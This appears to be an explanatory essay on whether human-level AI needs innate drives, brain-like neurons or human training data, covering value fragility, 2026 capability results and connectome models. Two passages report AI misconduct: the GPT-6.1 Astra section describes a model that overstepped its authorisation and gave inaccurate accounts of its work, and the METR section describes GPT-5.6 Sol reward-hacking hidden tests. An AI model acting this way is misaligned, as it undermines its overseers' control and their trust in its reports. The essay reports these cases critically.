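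Other people have less reason to be sure. Marblestone, who is enthusiastic about the theory, calls it "very speculative" and says it isn't obvious what experiment should come next. Solid evidence shows that the hypothalamus helps control social behaviour in rodents, but this doesn't establish that it detects other people's feelings in the way Byrnes proposes. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that the groups of neurons for friend and enemy are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science". He also hasn't worked out in detail how a person moves from one category to the other. This is a large gap, because in his theory the category determines whether someone else's pain feels bad or good.

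A reader of that post found another difficulty. The wish for approval can explain why people follow a norm, but punishing someone who breaks it brings approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign of good values, which leaves unexplained how punishment began. Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and Alice starts to treat Beth as an enemy for making her evening worse. After seeing many quarrels like this, people learn that anger at someone usually means disapproval of what that person did. They can then use anger to show others what they disapprove of, even something as harmless as baggy jeans. The reader found this plausible, but it depends on the same missing account of how friends become enemies.

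The wish for approval may not be innate. Byrnes argues that it is, because small children want admiration even when it brings them no obvious benefit, and because most adults would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help them more. The children are better evidence, because an adult could have learned over many years that the admiration of famous people is valuable, and then kept wanting it even when it wasn't.

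In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the Oxford psychologist Heyes rejects the common theory that people inherit specialised mental machinery for handling social rules. She thinks the evidence better supports an account based on cultural evolution. If she is right, engineers might not have to build in any machinery for norms, but they might still have to build in a drive for approval. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that norms began to spread early in human history because approval worked as a reward and disapproval as a punishment. This explanation requires that people already cared about approval.

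Social drives matter to the capability claim only if they make people more intelligent. Marblestone thinks they help, because someone who cares about status will try to learn from knowledgeable people and will share skills with friends but not enemies. Byrnes counts social instincts among the drives that intelligence doesn't require. Both could be right, because a social drive can speed up a child's education even if something else could have done the same. Byrnes wants to understand social instincts mainly because of the values claim.

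### Complex and fragile values

Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that human values are too complicated to fit into a short rule. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined a device that grants wishes. A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he wishes for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, so he would have to add another condition. Yudkowsky argued that no wish would be entirely safe unless the device shared all the man's standards for judging outcomes.

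*Value is Fragile* (2009) further claimed that losing one part of human value could ruin everything else. In Yudkowsky's example, a powerful mind that shared every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Most people would consider that future nearly worthless.

The argument from fragility is strongest for a machine that pursues its goals to the limit and has the power to do so. An assistant that sorts invoices all day, by contrast, can lack boredom without harming anyone. The argument from complexity applies best to values that somebody writes down as a list. People don't get their values from a list, so a machine might also develop complicated values without anyone describing them.

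Alex Turner and Quintin Pope built their reply on this point in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They start, as Byrnes does, from a cortex that learns from scratch and simple hardwired rewards. A baby who happens to taste juice learns to want it on sight, much as Byrnes's hungry animal learned to return to the berries, and an older child who knows more about the world will make plans to get some. Turner and Pope call such a group of learned influences a shard. A person has many shards, which come from different kinds of reward and are active in different situations. An adult's values come from all of them together, so they can be very complicated even if the original reward circuits were simple.

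If this is right, the recipe for producing human values could be fairly short, even if Yudkowsky is correct that nobody can write down the values themselves briefly. For example, in his account of sympathy, Byrnes tries to derive compassion, spite and a wish for admiration from one circuit.

But simple rewards that produce complicated values won't necessarily produce human ones. A different set of simple rewards would also produce complicated values, and people might find them horrifying. Upbringing probably can't make up the difference. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and the animals didn't develop human values. This shows that affection alone isn't enough, though it doesn't show how much is due to the animals' drives, because they also lack a human cortex. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a child responds to kindness because it has innate machinery for doing so,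 which designers would have to build into an AI.

So the values claim depends largely on how accurately the drives have to be copied. Turner and Pope's theory is very good news if many different sets of simple rewards lead to decent values. If only a few do, the right set could be simple and still take decades to find. Byrnes's own theory gives some reason to think the details matter. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact. She has the usual circuit, yet he expects her to grow up with a strong wish for admiration and comparatively little compassion. If a difference in sensitivity can change a person's values that much, an engineer could copy the right circuit and still produce bad values by setting its sensitivity wrong.

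Sutskever is more hopeful about kindness. He told Patel that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. He thinks human empathy arises because we model others with the same circuit we use to model ourselves, since that is the most efficient way. This resembles Byrnes's transient empathetic simulation, but Byrnes thinks the same signal also underlies envy and schadenfreude. A machine with a shared circuit could recognize that someone is in pain without being motivated to help.

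Sutskever also suggests that values seem fragile largely because of unreliable generalisation, a failure to apply what one has learned correctly in new situations. People appear to generalise much better than current AI, and he says nobody yet knows what would happen if machines generalised as well as people do. If he is right, some of the difficulty attributed to values comes from the learning network, and better drives wouldn't remove it.

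Byrnes expects this to become a practical problem. *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, describes a future in which researchers have built a brain-like learner with a slot in its code labelled "reward function". He thinks they won't know what to put there to get good outcomes as the system approaches human level. In the comments on *6 reasons why alignment-is-hard discourse seems alien*, he says he has strong concerns that approval reward, a human social drive, would fail in such a machine, but no proof that it would. In July 2026 he was still writing about human-like social drives as a way to make AI safe.

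### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a case that has some bearing on the values claim. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user for permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for describing its work to users.

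The new model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI finds it difficult to train a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. The company plans to look for the cause of the problem while continuing to refine the underlying model.

This supports the point that a model can become better at finishing tasks and worse at respecting limits. It is weaker evidence that innate drives are what such models lack. The findings come from one company's internal tests. OpenAI had also considered an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, fit to release, so changes to the training might fix the problem without anything like a human social instinct. People also exceed their authority and give misleading accounts of their work, despite having the full set of human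 drives.

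## The case that training on human data makes both unnecessary

Engineers did not build hunger, fear or shame into language models, and the models' networks resemble brains only loosely. The models can still write software, draft contracts and explain proofs, which is a good part of what capable people do at work. Supporters of the human-data view conclude that engineers can skip both the brain's biological detail and its innate drives. Byrnes, who disagrees, estimated in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that probably more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. The case for the human-data view depends mostly on results, and many of the important ones date from the second half of 2026.

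### From predicting text to pursuing a goal

During pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training then lowers this loss:

loss = −log(probability the network gave to the word that came next)

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next word in human text. Much of that text describes people who want something, such as a customer who argues for a refund or a programmer who reports a bug and tries one fix after another. To predict the next line well, the network has to keep track of what the person wants and which steps might get it. A pretrained network can therefore continue a plan, but it will continue a foolish plan just as readily if that is the likelier text.

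Preference training makes some continuations more likely than others. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, r, that fits their choices:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. If they actually choose it 90 per cent of the time, training widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high scores. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, because the scores are unreliable for answers unlike any that people compared.

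Training on tasks replaces human opinion with a check that a computer can run. Suppose a model makes ten attempts to repair a program and three of them pass the tests. The average reward is 0.3, so each successful attempt counts as +0.7 and each failure as −0.3, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Those steps often include running the tests, reading the error message and trying something else. After many such tasks, the model does these things without a reminder. Nothing in the model has to make failure unpleasant for it to behave like a determined person. The reward function is a separate program that developers can switch off when training ends, whereas a toddler's aversion to burns lasts for life.

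In a review quoted in the blog post *Note (2025-12-20 06:31)* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy attributes most of the progress of 2025 to longer training runs on tasks with checkable answers. The models stayed about the same size.

### The Bitter Lesson

People who favour this approach often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing power eventually outperform others by a large margin. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so these methods overtake programs with built-in human knowledge, which look best to researchers because they usually work as if their computing power were fixed. Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract.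 He concluded that researchers should build in methods of search and learning and leave out their own ideas about how minds work.

Sutton would probably tell designers to leave out both dendrites and a long list of social instincts. Karpathy (2025) writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* that language model researchers treat Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" almost as scripture, and routinely ask whether a new idea would benefit from more computing power without further work.

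The essay is decent evidence against writing hundreds of drives by hand, but weaker evidence against having any. A system that learns by reinforcement needs some reward function, and a short one takes little human knowledge to write, so supporters of the learner-plus-drives view can cite the essay too.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" fits language models less well than its popularity suggests. Sutton wanted machines that can discover things as people do, and he warned against filling them with what people have already discovered. Pretraining does fill a network with human discoveries, although the network extracts them from text by a general method and no engineer has to write them in. This can be interpreted as following the lesson or breaking it, and Sutton himself has argued against language models.

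### What the models could do by late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that test how efficiently a system learns something new. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released it in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000. Astra used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and needed about half as many actions per level as people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

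A model's score depends heavily on the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed the history when it grew too long. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings. So some of the earlier failures came from lost memory rather than an inability to work out the rules. ARC Prize doesn't consider a perfect score proof of general intelligence, because the games are more closed and predictable than the real world.

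On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had developed the proof with an internal version of the company's model, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct a day later.

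Alpöge guided much of the work. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and replaced the one technique that doesn't work for whole numbers with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Some of Claude's other steps went beyond the mathematics Alpöge had mastered. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" for the proof to come from AI and noted that no human yet fully understands it. The first version was about 17 million lines of Lean. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

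This is very strong evidence that training on human data doesn't limit a model to what people already know. It is much weaker evidence about work where no computer can check the answer.

### How long a job a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure AI ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a 40-hour horizon still fails half the tasks that typically take people 40 hours, and its own working time may differ.

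METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information.

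ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changed how METR handles human completion times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less certain. If the people whose times METR used were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that progress from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling could therefore hide changes in how fast models improve.

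Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs to get information about hidden tests, and once it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested the same way, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

The most important limit concerns judgement. In METR's November update, models did much worse on tasks with no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

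### Inside the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have the best view of whether models can do their own staff's work, though both have an interest in the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents went from completing 23 per cent to 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied a lot with the kind of work:

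| Research work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers also think they are better than the models at choosing what to investigate, though one who works on pretraining wasn't at all sure this would last.

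METR, an outside reviewer, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers and seldom by working alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check much of this. METR also warns that the index used to measure the models' improvement, which covers tasks that are easy to verify, may exaggerate the real improvement.

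In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from the companies' own data that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures can't be compared directly with METR's working week, because METR requires only a 50 per cent success rate and an expert in a field may need only a tenth of the time that METR's skilled programmers do. But even at the same success rate, Naam finds that projections from the benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The comparison over time is less certain, since OpenAI's researchers may hand over harder work as the models improve. Even so, messy work inside a company is clearly still harder for models than the benchmarks suggest.

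### Byrnes's missing core

Byrnes thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", by which he means a learning algorithm that lets one design take up almost any kind of work. The world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can figure out how without anyone first collecting data on the field and retraining them. He thinks language models make up for the missing algorithm with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

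His test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. He says he believes language models will never do this, whatever developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for that in the essay. He does argue that a better algorithm exists, because the human cortex is more or less uniform, the genome is small, and people invented farming and rockets. He guesses that a machine with the right algorithm could train itself from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card.

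If he is right about the cortex, a far more efficient method is possible, but an inefficient one might still reach human-level AI with enough data and computing. The company test is also stricter than a test of human-level AI needs to be. Groups of people build billion-dollar companies, but hardly any capable person could build one alone.

The results of 2026 have weakened part of Byrnes's case. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games without new training, which is a small version of figuring things out. Byrnes also compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann Hypothesis, which nobody had managed to prove for a long time, to argue that the algorithm could be simple and still be as hard to find. He expected language models to help find it only in the way that software libraries and Google do. Claude's part in proving the Riemann Hypothesis went well beyond that. If a language model finds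 Byrnes's algorithm, the human-data view will have been wrong about the final design, but training on human data will have been the way to reach it.

His doubt about long, self-directed projects has held up much better. The models in these results came nowhere close to running a company without people, and they did worst at METR's judgement tasks, where they had to decide what was worth doing.

### LeCun and Sutton on learning from text

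LeCun's 2022 paper proposed a design of his own and argued that larger language models would not be enough for human-level AI. One main reason was that much of what people know about the physical world never gets written down, so a model that learns from text has only shallow common sense. The other was that a model that produces one word after another can reason only in limited ways, because it doesn't search through possible actions and compare their results.

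LeCun's second reason, that models have "very limited reasoning", looks much weaker now. Models trained on checkable tasks write long chains of intermediate steps, drop the ones that fail and try others, and one of them has helped to settle a problem that mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years. This progress weakens LeCun's first reason less, because mathematics and programming consist entirely of symbols. OpenAI has demonstrated Astra laying out circuit boards and writing code for three-dimensional designs, but a company's demonstrations are weak evidence. Even if LeCun is right about robots, he could be wrong about human-level AI, which only has to do cognitive work.

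Sutton's objection is nearly the opposite of what others take from his essay. TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) summarises his objection as that people's biases enter a language model at every stage, through the text, the fine-tuning and the design of the rewards. Sutton would prefer a machine that learns more like an animal, by acting in the world, driven by built-in curiosity, and that never stops learning.

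Developers have moved some way towards his view. Models improve at tasks by training on their own attempts, which supports his emphasis on experience. But these models started from human text, and the newest results include no system that reached similar breadth without it. His complaint that models stop learning holds up better. The notes in ARC Prize's harness help a model remember what happened earlier in a game, but they don't change its network. A model that relies on such notes could still be useful, though probably less so as the notes grow, like an employee who has to reread a notebook every morning to recall the job.

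### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy accepts some of Sutton's criticism but doubts that anyone can build the machine Sutton wants. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within an hour or so, too soon to have learned this from scratch. Most of that ability comes from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He compares the resulting systems to ghosts, because they are imperfect copies of what people have written, while an animal's mind grows out of a body that has to survive.

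Karpathy allows that language models, which he calls ghosts, might be to animals what planes are to birds, a different way of doing the same thing. But in October 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the missing pieces would take about a decade. In *18th October 2025*, Willison (2025) quotes his list of agents' shortcomings: they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, were poor at using computers and couldn't remember what someone told them.

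A year later, parts of that list are out of date. Agents now use software well enough to finish nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, which would have been hard to believe from his description. Lasting memory has changed least. The difference in origin hasn't changed, and it may explain why models can have one ability without another that normally accompanies it in people. For example, a person who could supply the missing steps in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could almost certainly design one useful test for an AI system.

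### A child's data and a model's

A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Developers train large models on trillions of words, and a model trained on ten trillion has received roughly 137,000 times as many as the child. By that age, the child can hold a conversation, follow a story and learn a new board game from a few sentences of explanation.

LeCun has often replied that words are the wrong thing to count. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes. A language model trained on ten trillion words, at six bytes each, has received 60 trillion. But this comparison overstates the child's data, because most of what reaches the eyes repeats what was there a moment earlier. People who are blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence,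 so vision can't fully explain how children learn from so few words.

The 2026 results haven't closed this gap, because the models still learned from vast amounts of text. But they suggest that a model with that training can learn a new task quickly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed fewer actions than people to master unfamiliar games. In this respect it is more like LeCun's teenage driver than a small child.

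Whether the gap matters therefore depends on the job. Programming has plenty of text to learn from, and a computer can generate more practice. Far fewer records show how someone chose a research direction or rescued a failing company, and the results of those decisions may take years to appear. A learner that needs thousands of examples will do badly at this kind of work, even if it has read every textbook on the subject. This could be why models are so much weaker at judgement, although better ways of collecting feedback might help as much as a better learning algorithm.

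### Dispensable drives or borrowed ones

Language models can do a great deal of human work, even though no one built human drives into them. There are two quite different explanations for this.

Human-level AI may not need drives. An animal needs curiosity because nobody chooses its lessons, and it needs fear because learning about cliffs by falling off them could kill it. A developer chooses a model's lessons and can let it fail a million times without harm. Beyond these lessons, the model may need only a score for passing tests.

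Or perhaps the models have learned from what human drives produced. People wrote about what they feared, wanted, admired and argued over. They ran the experiments described in the training text out of curiosity, and made many of the corrections because they wanted to be right. A model that learns to predict this text also learns which questions people find interesting and which mistakes embarrass them. Preference training then adds a crude reward function, in which a high score stands in for human approval. Karpathy's remark about evolution points towards this reading, though he was talking about knowledge and not specifically about drives.

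Both readings fit the human-data view, because on either one engineers don't have to build the drives. But they predict different results when a model has to go beyond its training text. If drives are dispensable, a model with good enough feedback should keep improving in any field. If the model has instead picked up its drives from human text, its judgments about what is worth doing should become less reliable as it moves away from anything people have cared about and written down.

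Researchers could tell them apart by training two models on equal amounts of text containing the same facts. For one model, they would rewrite passages that express wants, fears or opinions of other people as neutral description. Both models would then get the same training on tasks. If they did equally well on long projects with little supervision, that would favour the dispensable reading. If the model trained on the neutral text knew as much but was worse at choosing what to do next, that would favour the borrowed one. The experiment would be expensive, and rewriting could not remove every trace of human motives, because people write even dry manuals only about subjects they think are worth explaining.

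Researchers could also let a group of models work for a long time on questions they choose themselves, with access to experiments and proof checkers but no new human writing. If the models had only borrowed their interests from people, those interests would probably narrow or drift into trivia, like the machine in Byrnes's example that studies the shapes of clouds forever. If the models kept finding questions that outside experts considered important, it would be hard to argue that they needed continued input from motivated humans. They would still have started with human text, so the strictest test is a system that has never seen any. If such a system became broadly competent in a rich environment, with one simple reward and no human data, it would show that intelligence needs neither human drives nor the data that people with those drives produce.

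The evidence so far fits both readings. METR's staff found no useful evaluations among those the models designed. This could mean that models have no interests of their own to guide them, or only that nobody has found a good way to train them on such tasks. In the work on the Riemann Hypothesis, a person chose the approach and Claude supplied much of the technique. This fits the borrowed reading, but Claude didn't have to choose a problem, so the proof doesn't show how well it would have chosen.

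## Does the detail of neurons and wiring matter?

Language models already do much of a capable person's work with units far simpler than neurons, which counts against the view that human-level AI requires copying the brain in full detail. Supporters of that view could reply that the things models still do badly, such as choosing what to work on, depend on something in real cells or wiring. Nobody can test that directly yet, but researchers can build models of neurons and small brains, leave out most of the biology, and check how much still works.

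### Imitating one neuron

Dettmers compared a neuron to a small convolutional network on the basis of its anatomy. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison by experiment. Their neuron was itself a simulation, a detailed model of a large cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with its whole tree of dendrites and a dozen kinds of ion channel (the pores that let charge through a cell's membrane). They sent it random input spikes, recorded its output, and trained artificial networks to predict from the same input whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. They did the same for some simpler targets:

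| What the network had to imitate | Network that matched it |
|---|---|
| A simple neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold | 1 unit between input and output |
| One dendritic branch with 9 synapses | 1 layer of 4 units |
| The whole cell without NMDA receptors | 1 layer of 128 units |
| The whole cell | 7 layers of 128 units |

The seven-layer network matched the cell closely. Given a random millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it didn't, the network rates a spike as more likely in the first about 99 per cent of the time. The published version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth needed as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the team's own institute, ELSC, puts the total at 600 to 900 ordinary artificial neurons for one real neuron.

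Most of this complexity came from one kind of receptor. An NMDA receptor lets in much more current when the voltage around it is already high, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses over the past few tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a single layer was enough. An engineer who thinks dendrites matter might need to copy only one mechanism, not the hundreds of molecules at each synapse.

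The figure of seven layers also depends partly on the network used to imitate the cell. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that their training didn't find. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their networks did nearly as well with four layers. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same simulated cell with a network built around slowly fading memories. It needed 53,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. A version that first adds up neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, needed only 8,000, or about six for each of the cell's 1,278 inputs. The new network was still more complex than a simple threshold neuron, since it needed well over a dozen memories and did much worse if it could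 only add its inputs together.

Even 8,000 may be far more than a machine needs, because imitating a cell is a different task from replacing its useful function. A programmer can produce the lobster's stomach rhythm, for example, in one line of code. The networks had to reproduce the exact timing of spikes in response to random input, and nobody knows how much of that timing a brain uses. Predicting a similar cell's average firing rate is easier and takes a smaller network. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which Poirazi and Mel did this with only two layers. ELSC leaves it to future research to find out which of the cell's abilities the brain uses.

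The study is good evidence that a cortical neuron can do more than one artificial unit, and that estimates of the brain's computing power should allow for this. It is weak evidence that a machine has to copy neurons, because the trained network reproduced the cell's output without any ion channels and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation. The experiment didn't test how a cell learns, which may depend on chemistry that these networks leave out.

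### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, and for decades it was the only complete connectome of any animal. Even with this diagram, no one has yet built a full computer emulation of the worm.

The main reason is that a wiring diagram leaves out too much, including whether each neuron excites or inhibits the others. Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron C, neuron B has six, and C fires when its input reaches 8. If A and B both excite C, activity in both gives an input of 16 and C fires. If B inhibits C instead, the input is 4 and C stays silent. The diagram is the same in both cases. With ten neurons of unknown type, more than a thousand different circuits would fit the same diagram, without counting differences in synapse strength or in how quickly each cell responds.

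Worm neurons also affect each other through chemicals that spread beyond the synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) mentions recordings from the worm *C. elegans* in which the wiring alone was a poor predictor of how activity would spread from one neuron to others.

Recording a living worm's neurons doesn't always show which ones make others fire. If neurons A and B always fire together just before C, switching A off can show which of them makes C fire. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to do this across the whole worm, using light to switch neurons on or off and recording how the others respond. They report that models based on the connectome and connected to a simulated body now reproduce specific worm behaviours, though this is a much less demanding test than matching what the neurons do. One recent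 example, which *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites, is a model by Zhao and colleagues (2024) that combines the worm's brain, body and surroundings.

The worm is a strong counterexample to the idea that a connectome is enough for an emulation. It doesn't follow that a machine would need the chemistry a connectome leaves out to be intelligent. An animal with 302 neurons may have to use each of them for several jobs, while an engineer can add more units.

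### A fly's brain made of identical simple neurons

In 2024 researchers published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model of 127,400 neurons and treated every neuron identically. Each one has a voltage that follows a short rule:

voltage change per millisecond = (input − (voltage − resting voltage)) / 20

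A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage has risen by 7, to −45, after which it resets. When a neighbour fires, each of its synapses onto the neuron adds 0.275 millivolts to the input, or subtracts it if the neighbour is inhibitory. The input then fades by nearly two-thirds every 5 milliseconds. If an excitatory neighbour has 100 synapses onto the neuron, one spike adds 27.5 millivolts to the input, but the input fades so quickly that the voltage peaks only about 4.3 millivolts above rest. If a second spike arrives 5 milliseconds after the first, their effects add up and the neuron fires about 3 milliseconds after the second spike.

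The 0.275 was the only number the team was free to choose. They took the rest from earlier measurements and models. To decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits other neurons, they used software predictions of its chemical transmitter. They didn't train the model.

They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. MN9 became active in every simulation. When the team shuffled the connection strengths but kept their overall distribution, MN9 became active in only 1 of 100 simulations.

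The team also made predictions and tested them in living flies, using light to switch on particular neurons:

| Model's prediction for MN9 when a cell type is switched on | Cell types | Flies extended the proboscis |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 11 | 10 |
| Inactive | 95 | 4 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent. But most cell types have nothing to do with MN9, so answering "inactive" for every type would have been right about 87 per cent of the time. Over all 164 predictions that the team could check, including ones about other neurons and behaviours, 91 per cent were correct. Excluding the 106 from this screen, the figure was 84 per cent, which is a fairer summary.

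Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weakly salty food, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and in living flies they did. The model also correctly predicted that they wouldn't stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same target, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. From the diagram, one would probably expect both to activate it. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The likely reason is that the second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the target.

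The model left out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, long-range chemical signals, and internal states such as hunger. It also assumed that every neuron is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself had no effect in the model. As one would expect from these simplifications, its errors mainly involved inhibitory neurons and one neuron that probably releases a signalling chemical called a neuropeptide.

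This may also explain why a fly looks easier to model than a worm with hundreds of times fewer neurons. Shiu and colleagues tested short paths from a sense to a movement, which depend heavily on direct excitation. The worm recordings measured how activity spreads in general. The fly model would probably do much worse if tested on mood, sleep or courtship.

### Wiring plus a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They knew the wiring for 64 types of cell, but not how quickly each type responds or how strong its synapses are. That left 734 unknown numbers in a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They set these numbers by training the network to detect motion in video, which they assumed is roughly what the circuit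 does. The training used no recordings from flies, so they could check the result against 26 earlier studies.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and focused on the ten that detected motion best. Taken together, these ten correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known. They also identified T4 and T5, the two families of cells already known to respond to movement in a particular direction.

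The team then tested the wiring and the training separately. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the network still predicted the preferences for light and dark correctly but did badly on direction. With training but only a rough diagram of which cell types connect to which, it predicted poorly. Predicting the fly's neurons therefore required both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

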